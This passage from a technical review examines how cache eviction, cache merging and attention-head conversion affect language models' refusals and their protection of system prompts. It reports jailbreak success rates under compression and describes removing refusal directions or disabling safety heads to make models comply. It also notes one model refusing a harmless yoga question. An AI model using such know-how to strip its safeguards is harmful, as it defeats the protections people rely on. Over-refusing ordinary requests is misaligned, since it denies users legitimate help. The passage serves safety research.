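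The timing of the deletion also matters. If the server deletes tokens only after the model has processed the whole prompt, the model computes the request's keys and values while it can still attend to the instruction, so they may retain some information from it. But an operator who uses the same system prompt for every user can save memory by compressing it in advance, and the model then processes the request without access to the deleted tokens.

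*Risk-Controlled KV-Cache Eviction* (2026) points out that large losses on individual requests are not necessarily rare when the average loss is small. An average loss of one point could mean that every answer is slightly worse or that one in a hundred fails completely. The paper proposes setting a tolerated loss for each request, measured against the same request with a full cache, and limiting how often requests exceed it.

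### Leaked system prompts

Alex Chen and colleagues tested whether eviction makes a model reveal its system prompt. They used Llama3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B with a version of IFEval, the instruction-following test, that places the instructions in the system prompt. Each system prompt contained a rule against disclosing the instructions and a task, such as a required answer format. They compressed only the system prompt, then sent either a request the task applied to or a request to repeat all previous instructions. They measured leakage by ROUGE-L recall, the share of the task's wording that reappears in the answer in the same order.

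When the rule came before the task, the models leaked little at low compression. They leaked more as the server evicted more tokens, but less again at very high compression. They mostly kept following the task, with little loss even when few tokens remained. In an example from the conference version of the paper (2026), the task is to begin every answer with "Here is the answer:". When asked for its instructions, the model begins with exactly these words and then recites the rule and the task. An operator who checked only whether the model still followed the task would miss the leak.

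A calculation shows how such a curve can arise. Suppose the rule has 80 tokens, the task that follows has 120, and StreamingLLM always keeps the first four tokens of the prompt.

| Share evicted | Rule tokens kept | Task tokens kept |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40 of 80 | 120 of 120 |
| 40% | 4 of 80 | 116 of 120 |
| 70% | 4 of 80 | 56 of 120 |
| 90% | 4 of 80 | 16 of 120 |

At 40% compression, the model has lost almost all of the rule but can still recite nearly the whole task, while at 90% it has little left to reveal. The risk is therefore greatest at intermediate compression, and an operator who tested only a full cache and a very small one could miss it.

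Models using StreamingLLM and SnapKV leaked the most, and these two methods also kept much more of the task instruction than of the rule. However, evicting equal shares of both instructions is not enough to prevent leaks. K-Norm came closest to doing this, but it selected poorly which tokens to evict from each, so the models followed the task less well and still leaked.

Models also lost the ability to follow some kinds of instruction faster than others. When a prompt contained several instructions, Llama3 with StreamingLLM almost always answered in the requested language at low compression, but it quickly lost this ability as compression increased. A model with a good average score on IFEval may therefore still fail to follow a particular instruction.

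### Instruction order and fair eviction

When Alex Chen and colleagues put the rule after the task, the models' ability to follow the task fell quickly as compression increased. Most of the methods keep more of whichever instruction comes last. StreamingLLM keeps the most recent tokens by design, and SnapKV ranks tokens by the attention they receive from the end of the prompt, which lies inside the last instruction. H2O has a similar bias because tokens tend to attend to their neighbours. But K-Norm kept more of the earlier instruction, and TOVA kept more of the rule in either position. The researchers suspect that TOVA does this because of the rule's commanding tone, but they did not test this.

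Moving the rule to the end therefore protects it at the expense of the task. The researchers propose fair eviction, which keeps the same share of each instruction:

$$\frac{b_X}{n_X} = \frac{b_Y}{n_Y}$$

Here $n_X$ and $n_Y$ are the numbers of tokens in the two instructions, and $b_X$ and $b_Y$ are the numbers kept. In the example above, with 40% evicted, the server would keep about 48 rule tokens and 72 task tokens instead of 4 and 116. The original method still selects which tokens to keep within each instruction, but attention-based methods count only attention from the same instruction.

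The researchers measured the benefit by adding half the gain in task accuracy to half the reduction in leakage, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the averages for 40% to 70% eviction.

| Method | Gain, Llama3 8B | Gain, Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| StreamingLLM | 0.220 | 0.183 |
| SnapKV | 0.047 | 0.048 |
| TOVA | 0.025 | 0.016 |
| H2O | 0.006 | 0.020 |
| K-Norm | 0.024 | 0.014 |

Alex Chen and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent. All ten gains are positive, but four are smaller than their reported spread: both TOVA gains, H2O on Llama3, and K-Norm on Qwen2.5. Only StreamingLLM, which had the strongest bias to correct, improved a lot.

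They also tried a whitelist, which forces the server to keep the key phrase of the confidentiality rule. On Qwen2.5, this worked better than fair eviction for every method except StreamingLLM, with a gain of 0.114 for H2O. But someone has to pick the phrase, and a whitelist protects only the rules that person thought of. Gupta (2025) proposed something similar in *The Safety Tax of Cache Compression*, a report published with code on GitHub. According to Kang Chen and colleagues (see the section on measurement), Gupta found that eviction reduced safety and that pinning the safety policy's tokens in the cache lessened the harm. Their summary is a single sentence without figures, so it is weak evidence about the size of either effect.

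Fair eviction and whitelists both require the server to locate where each instruction begins and ends. That is easy for a fixed system prompt but hard in a running conversation. Alex Chen and colleagues tested only compression done in advance. Fair eviction also treats all instructions as equally important, but an operator might prefer to lose part of a style guide and keep every word of a privacy rule.

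Another test used a system prompt containing examples for a question-classification task. With 1,000 to 2,000 words, the results resembled those on IFEval. With 3,000 to 4,000 words, the models leaked the prompt even with a full cache, and compression only made them reproduce it less accurately. A tester who looked only at the change in leakage would wrongly conclude that eviction had made the model better at protecting the prompt.

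### Plain harmful requests

Refusals learned in training seem to survive the eviction of cached tokens better than rules in the prompt do. In the main test by Kang Chen and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B refused about as often after eviction as before, according to a classifier, and the model's accuracy on 100 mathematics and logic questions stayed at 50%.

Two variations of the test had slightly worse results. When the researchers left out the safety instructions, the model refused 199 of 200 requests with the full cache and 195 after eviction. When they used 4-bit weights, it refused 199 and 194. The reported p-values, 0.125 and 0.0625, are possible only if the model lost four and five refusals, respectively, and gained none. Neither loss is statistically significant, and both variations used the same 200 requests, so they aren't independent evidence. But the model also lost more refusals than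 it gained on the official HarmBench prompts. Together, the results suggest that eviction lowers the refusal rate by perhaps a few percentage points.

The test favours the model in two ways. The harmful request comes last, so an eviction rule that keeps the most recent tokens never deletes it. The model also processes the request before the server deletes anything. It would have neither advantage if the request came in the middle of a long conversation.

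### Attacks on evicted and merged caches

Ma and colleagues tested disguised requests by running four published attacks (GCG, ReNeLLM, Cipher and the In-Context Attack) on LLaMA-2-7B, Vicuna-7B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, with 50 harmful requests from AdvBench. They compared full caches with SnapKV and with CAM at several cache sizes. The table gives the range of attack success rates across those sizes.

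| Attack | Model | Full cache | SnapKV | CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | LLaMA-2 | 54% | 16–32% | 16–32% |
| GCG | Vicuna | 86% | 76–80% | 32–74% |
| ReNeLLM | LLaMA-2 | 27% | 0–22% | 0–18% |
| ReNeLLM | Mistral | 90% | 30–90% | 30–84% |
| Cipher (Caesar) | LLaMA-2 | 42% | 40–50% | 2–4% |
| In-Context | LLaMA-2 | 0% | 0% | 20–34% |
| In-Context | Vicuna | 50% | 50% | 52–74% |
| In-Context | Mistral | 80% | 84–88% | 80–88% |
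| In-Context | Qwen2.5 | 0% | 2–4% | 2–4% |

With 50 requests, each success adds 2 points to the rate, so the small differences mean little. The 27% for ReNeLLM on LLaMA-2 cannot come from 50 requests, because that would require 13.5 successes. Ma and colleagues do not explain this figure.

Eviction often made the attacks less successful, which Ma and colleagues call accidental robustness. They argue that the text an attack adds to the harmful request draws the model's attention away from the request, so SnapKV ranks the request low and deletes it. If so, the attack fails because the model has lost the request, not because it has become better at refusing. The scoring can't distinguish a refusal from an irrelevant answer, because the judge, GPT-4o-mini, gives both a 1 on a scale of 1 to 10, where only a 10 counts as a successful attack.

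The results at different cache sizes support this reading. When SnapKV kept only 32 tokens, the ReNeLLM attack succeeded 32% of the time on Vicuna. With 128 tokens it succeeded 86% of the time, compared with 82% for the full cache. The apparent protection was therefore limited to caches so small that the model would probably struggle with many harmless prompts too, although Ma and colleagues did not test ordinary tasks at those sizes.

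Their second explanation is that GCG had fitted its strings to the full-cache model. The fall from 54% to between 16% and 32% on LLaMA-2 therefore shows how much less effective those strings are when replayed on the compressed model, not how effective a new search on that model would be.

According to *AnchorKV* (Ni and Lao, 2026), earlier work on the RobustKV defence found that SnapKV barely changed the success rate of the GCG attack at typical compression rates. This fits the results for Vicuna better than those for LLaMA-2, since SnapKV lowered the attack's success rate on Vicuna by only 6 to 10 points.

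### Why merging weakened LLaMA-2's refusals

LLaMA-2 resisted the In-Context Attack on all 50 requests with its full cache, but with CAM and a 512-token cache the attack succeeded on 17, or 34% (Wilson interval 22% to 48%). All 17 changes were toward success, which would happen by chance about once in 131,000 trials if changes in either direction were equally likely. The harm is therefore well established for this model and attack, but how it depends on cache size is not, since the success rate was 20% with 128 tokens, 34% with 512 and 20% with 1,024.

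Ma and colleagues traced the problem to the first two layers. When CAM merged tokens only in the first layer, the attack succeeded 6% of the time. When it merged tokens in the first two layers, the attack succeeded 34% of the time, as often as when it merged them in every layer. In LLaMA-2's early layers, CAM adds the values of many tokens to just a few remaining ones. This gives the remaining tokens large, jumbled values, which later layers then use as input.

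Ma and colleagues also measured the entropy of each head's attention, which is high when a head spreads its attention evenly and low when it concentrates on a few tokens. With merging, LLaMA-2's entropy fell in the early layers and rose sharply in the later ones, where attention became diffuse. They call this functional head collapse and argue that it destroys the signals that normally lead the model to refuse. Mistral's entropy hardly changed. The layer experiment is good evidence of where the damage starts because it changed the layers directly, but the entropy measurements show only that the collapse and the lost refusals occur together.

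Their repair, Safe-CAM, makes a head less likely to merge a token the more often it has already done so:

$$P = \frac{P_{\text{base}}}{1 + 0.1\,c}$$

$P_{\text{base}}$ is CAM's original merging probability and $c$ is the number of merges that head has made so far. The probability falls to half its original value after 10 merges and to a tenth after 90. With Safe-CAM, the In-Context Attack again failed on all 50 requests, although zero successes in 50 trials is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%. Since Safe-CAM uses no more memory than CAM, it presumably evicts the tokens it doesn't merge. That makes it more like plain eviction, which had not weakened LLaMA-2 against this attack.

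An ordinary quality check would have revealed this failure. On HotpotQA, a test whose questions draw on several documents, LLaMA-2 scored 31.3 with a full cache, 2.0 with CAM and 26.2 with Safe-CAM.

Merging did serious harm only in LLaMA-2-7B and its fine-tuned version, Vicuna, which have multi-head attention. Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B have grouped-query attention, but the results don't establish that this protects a model. The models also differ in training and had different system prompts, and 80% of the In-Context Attacks succeeded against Mistral even with its full cache, which left little room for an increase. Ma and colleagues changed only the caches, so their results don't show what happens when a developer converts a model's heads. The two kinds of change can interact, however, because query heads in a group share their cached entries, and deleting an entry removes it for all of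 them. A safety test of eviction on a multi-head model therefore doesn't cover a grouped-query conversion of that model with the same eviction rule.

### A rise measured with a keyword judge

Ni and Lao found a large increase in attack success under eviction. They tested Llama-3.1-8B with FastKV, which sends all tokens through the first part of the network but passes only some of them, in this case 25%, to the remaining layers. This is more drastic than deleting finished cache entries, because the later layers never process the other tokens. The success rate of the AdvPrompter attack rose from 0.299 with the full cache to 0.632 with FastKV when Mistral-NeMo was the attacker, and from 0.440 to 0.506 when Llama-3.1-8B itself was the attacker. These are averages over ten random seeds, so chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain the larger rise.

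A more serious concern is that Ni and Lao counted an attack as successful if the answer contained none of a list of refusal phrases. Kang Chen and colleagues' results for Llama-3.2-3B suggest that errors in this kind of scoring could account for the entire 33-point rise. Ma and colleagues also report that keyword scoring produced many false positives on compressed caches, so they used GPT-4o-mini to judge answers instead.

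Ni and Lao describe a failure they call template-mode regression, in which the compressed model produces stock safety text, such as a list of mental-health resources, instead of responding to the request. Such a list doesn't help anyone do harm, but the judge counts it as a successful attack unless it contains one of the refusal phrases.

Tests of AnchorKV, the proposed repair, show the problem more clearly. AnchorKV compares the average keys of harmful and harmless prompts, and lowers the rank of tokens whose keys point in the harmful direction. The parameter $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty, and $\lambda = 0$ gives plain FastKV. The table shows results from a single seed, along with the average LongBench score, which was 49.2 with a full cache.

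| Penalty $\lambda$ | Attack success | LongBench |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.68 | 47.6 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 47.5 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 46.6 |
| 100 | 0.55 | 44.8 |
| 300 | 0.78 | 43.7 |

Ni and Lao attribute the rebound at high penalties to template-mode regression. If they are right, many of the supposed successes at $\lambda = 300$ are stock safety text, and some of those at $\lambda = 0$ may be too. The low success rates at intermediate penalties are also uncertain, because boilerplate such as "I cannot assist" counts as a refusal even when it is unrelated to the request.

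Some of the increase may still be real. Kang Chen and colleagues found no drop in the keyword rate when the prompt had no filler, and AdvBench requests are usually a single sentence. But they used a different method and model, so their result doesn't rule out a judging error. Having a classifier and a few people label the same answers would show how much of the increase is real.

### Why the studies disagree

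Ma and colleagues, like Ni and Lao, say that an attack's added text draws the model's attention, so the eviction rule deletes parts of the harmful request. Ma and colleagues conclude that the model then has nothing harmful to answer, whereas Ni and Lao conclude that it has too little evidence of harm to refuse.

Both could be true at different levels of compression. When a harmful request is partly deleted, a model might fail to detect the harm but still have enough of the request to answer it. With nearly all of the request gone, it could do neither. Attack success would then rise and later fall as compression increased, as leakage did in Alex Chen's experiments. The ReNeLLM results offer little support for this. With a 128-token SnapKV cache, the success rate was 4 points higher than with the full cache on Vicuna and Qwen2.5 (two requests out of 50) and lower on the other two models.

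The judges probably explain more of the disagreement. Suppose eviction confuses a model so much that it answers 30 of 100 attacks with irrelevant text. A keyword list would count those 30 answers as successful attacks, while a judge that requires full, harmful help would count them as failed attacks. Eviction would therefore look dangerous in Ni and Lao's test and protective in Ma's.

In Ma's study, the effect of compression on attack success varied with the compression method, the attack and the model. On LLaMA-2, the In-Context Attack never succeeded with SnapKV but succeeded up to 34% of the time with CAM. CAM made GCG less successful on the same model. CAM barely changed Qwen2.5's resistance to the In-Context Attack, so a result for one model may not hold for another. Differences between judges cannot explain these contrasts, because GPT-4o-mini scored everything.

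The length of the prompt and the source of the rule matter too. Kang Chen and colleagues saw the keyword rate fall sharply only with long prompts, whereas Ma's lowest attack success rates came from caches of a few dozen tokens. Alex Chen's models lost a rule that appeared only in the system prompt, much of which the server had deleted before the user's message arrived. Qwen2.5-3B had learned in training to refuse harmful requests, so it could keep refusing after the server evicted its safety instructions.

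## Studies of where refusal sits inside the network

Without a direct test of refusals before and after a conversion to shared heads, the closest evidence comes from experiments on the internals of models that already refuse. The conversion changes the key and value matrices in every attention layer, but it need not change the feed-forward layers, which follow the attention layers and process each token separately. It therefore puts refusals at risk if they depend on particular heads, but they may survive if they depend on the feed-forward weights. Researchers have found evidence for both kinds of dependence, and the two findings are compatible.

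### The refusal direction

A model keeps a vector of several thousand numbers for each token, and every attention and feed-forward layer adds its output to that vector. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they found one direction in the residual stream that largely controls whether the model refuses.

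They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through the model and averaged the vectors for each group. The difference between the two averages is a candidate for the refusal direction:

$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

They calculated this difference at every layer and at each of the chat-template tokens that follow the instruction. From these candidates, they picked the one that best stopped refusals when removed and caused them when added, with little other change in behaviour. To remove a direction from a vector $x$, they subtracted the part of $x$ that lies along it:

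$$x' = x - \hat{r}\,\hat{r}^\top x$$

Here $\hat{r}$ is $r$ scaled to length 1. If the harmful average were (3, 1) and the harmless one (1, 1), $r$ would be (2, 0), and removing the component along $r$ would turn (3, 1) into (0, 1).

Removing the direction at every layer and token made the models answer many harmful requests they had refused before, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction changed MMLU scores by at most 1.4 points in the largest model of each family. If a conversion damaged this direction, an ordinary quality check could therefore miss the damage.

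Later work has complicated the idea of a single direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports distinct directions for 11 categories of refusal, although steering along any of them led to a similar trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares safety refusals with refusals to answer questions beyond the model's knowledge. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were closest (1 would mean identical). A classifier trained on safety refusals recognized knowledge refusals with 80% to 86% accuracy, but one trained on knowledge refusals recognized safety refusals with only 58% to 63% accuracy, not far above chance. So if a converted model still declines questions beyond its knowledge,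 a tester can't assume that it still refuses harmful requests.

Llama-3-8B, one of the models Arditi studied, has a refusal direction even though it has had shared attention heads from the start. The doubt therefore applies only to models whose heads are merged after safety training.

### Single heads that matter

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, looked for heads whose removal makes a model answer harmful requests. They score a head $h$ on a request $q$ by how much disabling it changes the model's output probabilities:

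$$\mathrm{Ships}(q, h) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(q;\theta)\,\|\,p(q;\theta \setminus h)\big)$$

$\theta$ is the full model, $\theta \setminus h$ is the model with the head disabled, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence. Since the full model almost always refuses, a large change probably means that disabling the head has made refusal less likely.

They disabled attention heads in two ways. The first multiplies a head's query or key matrix by a tiny number, which brings all its attention scores close to zero. The head then gives every token the same weight but still adds an output of ordinary size. The second multiplies the value matrix by a tiny number, which leaves the attention weights unchanged but shrinks the output to almost nothing.

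The experiments used Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna-7b, which both have multi-head attention. When Zhou and colleagues picked the highest-scoring head for each request and flattened its attention, the attack success rate rose from 4% to 64% on Llama-2 and from 27% to 55% on Vicuna. They also used a version of the score based on the model's internal activations to pick one head for a whole set of requests. The table gives the change in attack success rate, in percentage points, when they disabled that head.

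| Model and method | Malicious Instruct | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, flattened attention | +63 | +58 |
| Llama-2, shrunken output | +1 | −1 |
| Vicuna, flattened attention | +13 | +24 |
| Vicuna, shrunken output | +11 | +16 |

Only a few of Llama-2's 1,024 attention heads had much effect on refusal individually. The most important was head 26 in layer 2. Disabling the safety heads barely lowered the model's scores on ordinary reasoning tests.

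The size of the effect depends on the set-up. The rise to 64% came with a plain question-and-answer template instead of Llama-2's own. With the official template and system prompt, the attack success rate started at 0 and rose to a little over 30%. The judge was a keyword list, so it could have counted soft refusals as harmful answers. It could also have counted harmful answers as refusals, because the list included common words such as "However" and "In fact".

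### Flattened attention and averaged keys

Averaging keys can flatten attention, as in the earlier example of two heads with opposite preferences. On Llama-2, flattening was much more harmful than shrinking. A possible reason is that other heads can make up for a missing output, while a flattened head still adds output from the wrong tokens. But each method ranks the heads by its own effect, and the two top-ten lists for Llama-2 barely overlap, so the table doesn't compare the methods on the same heads.

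A conversion merges all the heads, so the important ones can't be spared by chance. Going from 32 to 8 key-value heads per layer would put Llama-2's 1,024 heads into 256 groups of four, and head 26's keys would be only a quarter of their group's average.

Averaging real key matrices doesn't usually flatten attention completely. Zhou and colleagues tested something similar by replacing the key matrix of head 26 with the mean over all heads. On three harmful prompts, the attention pattern changed but did not become uniform. They report that scores on ordinary tasks held up, but give no refusal rate for this version. Averaging over all heads is also a harsher test than a real conversion, which averages only the heads within each group.

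### Moving weights from a safe model to an unsafe one

In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) took a model without safety training, replaced some of its weights with those of a safety-trained model of the same design, and counted how many harmful requests it then refused. They used two pairs of models, one based on Qwen2 and the other on Llama-3.1-8B. Each test set contained only harmful requests that the safety-trained model refused and the other answered, so the refusal rate should range from 0% with no weights replaced to 100% with all of them replaced.

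| Model pair and test set | Attention weights replaced | Feed-forward weights replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2, TwinPrompt | 5 of 30 refused | 19 of 30 refused |
| Qwen2, SGXSTest | 2 of 30 | 17 of 30 |
| Qwen2, AdvBench | 10 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Qwen2, larger check | 8 of 100 | 61 of 100 |
| Llama-3.1, TwinPrompt | 5 of 30 | 21 of 30 |
| Llama-3.1, SGXSTest | 0 of 30 | 4 of 30 |
| Llama-3.1, AdvBench | 0 of 30 | 17 of 30 |

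The feed-forward weights carried over far more refusals than the attention weights in every case. This may be partly because Llama-3.1-8B has about four times as many feed-forward weights as attention weights. The feed-forward weights also led to more refusals of harmless requests, 33 out of 100 in the larger check compared with 2 for the attention weights.

However, the feed-forward weights alone did not account for all the refusals. In the larger check, the safety-trained model refused all 100 requests, while the two hybrids together refused at most 69. At least 31 refusals therefore depended on a combination of weights that neither hybrid had.

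Zong and colleagues also place refusal mainly in layers 8 to 11, because that block of feed-forward weights came first in all six of their searches for the best combination. The evidence for this is weaker. In the larger check, that block alone produced 13 refusals out of 100, and layers 20 to 23 produced 11. On one of the test sets with the Llama pair, no single block produced any refusals, so the search chose by counting other safe answers. The effect of depth also differed between the pairs. On AdvBench, replacing all the attention and feed-forward weights in the first half of the network gave 10 refusals in each pair, but replacing those in the second half gave 18 with Qwen2 and none with Llama-3.1.

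### Storing a refusal and finding the evidence for it

Disabling a head shows whether the model uses it, while transplanting weights shows whether safety training changed them in a way that matters. A head could be essential for refusing but barely change during safety training, in which case transplanting it would have little effect.

Zhou and colleagues replaced a safety-trained model's attention weights with those of its base model, which had no safety training, and the model remained almost as safe. Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna, which come from the same base model, also share many of their important heads. The heads therefore seem to acquire their role largely in pre-training, and safety training may train the feed-forward layers to use the information these heads provide.

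Feed-forward layers alone could not make a model refuse some requests and answer others. The last tokens before the answer belong to the chat template and are the same for every request. Because a feed-forward layer processes each token separately, its output at those tokens would be the same whether the user had asked how to build a bomb or bake a cake, unless attention had carried information there from the request. In Qwen 1.8B, Arditi and colleagues examined the eight heads that contribute most to the refusal direction and found that they normally attend to the instruction. When an adversarial suffix stopped the model from refusing, those heads attended to the suffix instead, and their contribution dropped. The researchers tested only one model and one suffix.

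Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, found a similar split between attention and feed-forward layers in four newer models. Attention provided most of the signal that separates harmful from harmless requests. The contributions of the feed-forward layers were more spread out, and some worked against refusal. Yet making the models comply required removing the refusal direction from more feed-forward layers than attention layers (32 versus 13 across the four models).

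A conversion could therefore weaken refusals without changing any feed-forward weights. Suppose one attention head carries evidence of harm to the last template token, and its value is 2 at the harmful word and 0 at the only other token. With 0.88 of its attention weight on the harmful word, the head outputs 1.76. If averaging the keys reduces that weight to 0.5, the output falls to 1.0. A feed-forward unit that promotes refusal only when its input exceeds 1.5 would then no longer do so.

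### Heads that suppress refusals

Merging heads could also make a model refuse more. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, studied reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering. They trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal activations whether it would refuse. In several poorly aligned models, the predicted chance of refusal stayed high while the model reasoned about a harmful request, then fell sharply at the last few tokens before the answer.

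To find the cause, they fed each head's output into the classifier separately. A small number of heads, mostly in deeper layers, lowered the refusal score. Disabling 3% of the heads brought the attack success rate below 10%. Before that, two of the models had rates of 31% and 32% on JailbreakBench.

Averaging a head that suppresses refusal with its neighbours might weaken it and so restore refusals, or it might spread its influence to heads that had supported refusal. The scores can't show which would happen, because they are calculated as if each head's output went straight to the end of the network, although later layers would process it first. Yin and colleagues also note that they did not examine the feed-forward layers closely, and that models can partly compensate for a disabled head, which makes its importance hard to measure.

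### Disagreement about location

Different methods place refusal in different parts of the network. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, *C-ΔΘ* (2026) locates most of the relevant feed-forward channels in layers 1 to 6 and the final layer. It finds few in the middle layers, where Zong and colleagues found their strongest block. *ASGuard* (2025) reused Zhou's search method and found safety-related heads scattered over early and late layers.

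The effect of a single head is also in dispute. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) describes an experiment that replaced one head's output at the final token with its output from a prompt the model had answered. For the strongest heads, this turned only 3 of 49 refusals of harmless requests into answers and changed none of the 10 refusals of harmful requests. With only 10 harmful requests, the true rate for them could be as high as 26%. The intervention was milder than Zhou's because it changed a head at one token instead of throughout the prompt. An early head such as Llama-2's head 26 could affect refusals through many later layers, and a change at the final token alone would miss most of that effect.

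A developer therefore can't take a published list of heads or layers and assume that protecting them will preserve refusals in another model.

### From removed heads to merged heads

The head experiments probably overstate the danger of a conversion. Merged heads keep their own queries, and a developer can group or align the heads before merging them to limit the damage. Retraining can then rebuild a lost function, possibly in other heads. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) proposes disabling heads at random during training so that safety depends on more of them. A developer might use this training before a conversion, but nobody seems to have tried it.

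But retraining may not restore refusals if the training text lacks harmful requests. The conversion also disturbs all the heads at once, whereas Zhou and colleagues disabled only a few at a time. Early layers may need extra care. *Align Attention Heads Before Merging Them* reports that its gradual conversion replaced the heads nearest the input last, because changing them affects every later layer. Llama-2's most important safety head is in an early layer, and cache merging damaged that model's refusals through its effect on the first two layers.

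The transplant results give some reason for optimism about methods that freeze the feed-forward layers, such as Wang and colleagues' selective retraining. The conversion leaves intact whatever safety training stored in those layers, but refusals survive only if the new heads pass the layers similar information.

### An experiment that would decide

Researchers could test the prediction directly on Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses reliably and has known safety heads. They would divide the heads in each layer into eight groups and make two altered versions. One would merge the groups that contain the highest-scoring safety heads. The other would merge the same number of groups without such heads, from the same layers. Both versions should raise perplexity by about the same amount, so that a difference in refusals does not just reflect general damage.

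The researchers would then give the same harmful requests to both versions and to a rerun of the original, and compare their refusal flip rates. This part needs no retraining and little computing. Zhou and colleagues scored the heads in about 6 GPU-hours, while generating full answers with each head disabled in turn would have taken an estimated 850.

A higher flip rate in the version with merged safety heads would show that the head scores predict the effect of merging. If the rates were equal, and the test was large enough to detect a meaningful difference, results from disabling heads would be of little use in predicting the effects of conversion. The researchers should next retrain both versions, along with an unmerged control, on the same text. If the gap closed, retraining would have repaired the damage from merging. If it remained, developers would have a reason to leave the groups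 containing safety heads unmerged, though this would make the cache slightly larger.

To help explain the result, the researchers could project the activations at the last template token onto the original model's refusal direction before and after merging, while the feed-forward weights are still unchanged. A smaller projection on harmful requests after merging would suggest that the merged heads no longer pass along the evidence that a request is harmful. After retraining, the researchers would have to recalculate the direction, because training may have changed it.

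## What released model pairs and served endpoints show

Developers sometimes release two versions of a model that differ mainly in their attention mechanism, and many companies run the same open model on their own servers. Researchers can compare these versions at the sizes people use, whereas most of the experiments described so far used models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. But the versions often differ in several ways, and few of the comparisons include harmful requests.

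### DeepSeek's change to sparse attention

In September 2025, DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp, an experimental successor to its model V3.1-Terminus. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), the only change to the architecture was sparse attention, in which each token attends to a selection of the earlier tokens instead of all of them. A small added component, the indexer, makes the selection. For the current token $t$, it gives each earlier token $s$ the score

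$$I_{t,s} = \sum_j w_{t,j}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(q_{t,j}\cdot k_s)$$

The sum runs over the indexer's own small heads. The queries $q$ and weights $w$ come from the current token, the key $k$ comes from the earlier one, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The model then attends to the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores, which is 1.6% of a context of 128,000 tokens. Unlike eviction, this deletes nothing, so the model can skip a token at one step and select it at the next. DeepSeek cut its prices by more than half when it released the model.

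DeepSeek converted the base version of V3.1-Terminus to sparse attention in two stages. It first trained only the indexer, on 2.1 billion tokens, to predict how much attention the existing heads together gave each earlier token. It then turned on token selection and trained all the weights on another 943.7 billion tokens. Finally, it gave the model the same kind of post-training as V3.1-Terminus, including alignment with human preferences, and used sparse attention throughout.

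DeepSeek deliberately matched the training configurations of the two models so that it could measure the effect of sparse attention. It published scores on 14 tests, including these:

| Test | V3.1-Terminus | V3.2-Exp |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 85.0 | 85.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 21.7 | 19.8 |
| HMMT 2025 (competition mathematics) | 86.1 | 83.6 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 88.4 | 89.3 |
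| SWE Verified (software repair) | 68.4 | 67.8 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 38.5 | 40.1 |
| BrowseComp-zh (web research in Chinese) | 45.0 | 47.9 |

V3.2-Exp scored higher on seven of the 14 tests, lower on six and the same on one. It did worse on five of the eight tests without tools and better on five of the six with tools. DeepSeek gives no error margins, so this pattern may be due to chance. Many answers can also change even when scores stay similar, as Dutta and colleagues found with compressed weights.

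The other comparisons were also favourable. On Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers, the ratings were close. In independent tests with long documents, V3.2-Exp scored four points higher on AA-LCR and did better on several measures of Fiction.liveBench.

None of DeepSeek's comparisons measured refusals. No outside evaluator appears to have published a safety test of the pair, although DeepSeek kept V3.1-Terminus available for comparison testing until October 15, 2025.

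DeepSeek post-trained V3.2-Exp after changing its attention, so the model learned its refusals with sparse attention already in place. Equal refusal rates would have suggested that the same safety training works with either kind of attention, but not that a model already trained to refuse would still do so after a later conversion.

The test would also need long prompts. With 2,048 tokens or fewer, the indexer selects every token, so the model attends to the same tokens as with full attention. AdvBench requests are far shorter, so any difference on them would come from the extra training. To test the indexer's selection, a tester could put a confidentiality rule at the start of a prompt, add 50,000 tokens of documents, and then ask for the confidential information. The model can follow the rule only if the indexer selects the rule's tokens, or selects other tokens that already carry the rule's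 content.

In November 2025, DeepSeek announced that its demonstration code had applied rotary position encoding incorrectly in the indexer, which selects the tokens for the main attention step. The two steps arrange the rotated pairs of numbers differently, and the code had used the wrong arrangement for the indexer. This error could have degraded the model's performance. Anyone who tested the model with that code may have tested a version that selected the wrong tokens, although the weights were correct.

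### Why MiniMax returned to full attention

MiniMax, another Chinese developer, tried cheaper attention but decided against using it in its M2 model. Haohai Sun, who led the model's pre-training, explained why in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, which MiniMax (2025) also published on Hugging Face on October 30. Full attention here means that every token can attend to all earlier ones. A model with full attention can still share heads, as in grouped-query attention.

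An earlier model, MiniMax-Text-01, combined full attention with linear attention, which compresses earlier tokens into a fixed-size state. On MMLU, LongBench and two other common tests, the combination looked as good as full attention alone. But at a larger scale, the model was clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning, which requires combining several pieces of information. MiniMax then developed a smaller test for this weakness and improved the design until it seemed to match full attention. Sun writes that nobody knew whether the smaller test would predict performance in larger models, or whether the design had other weaknesses.

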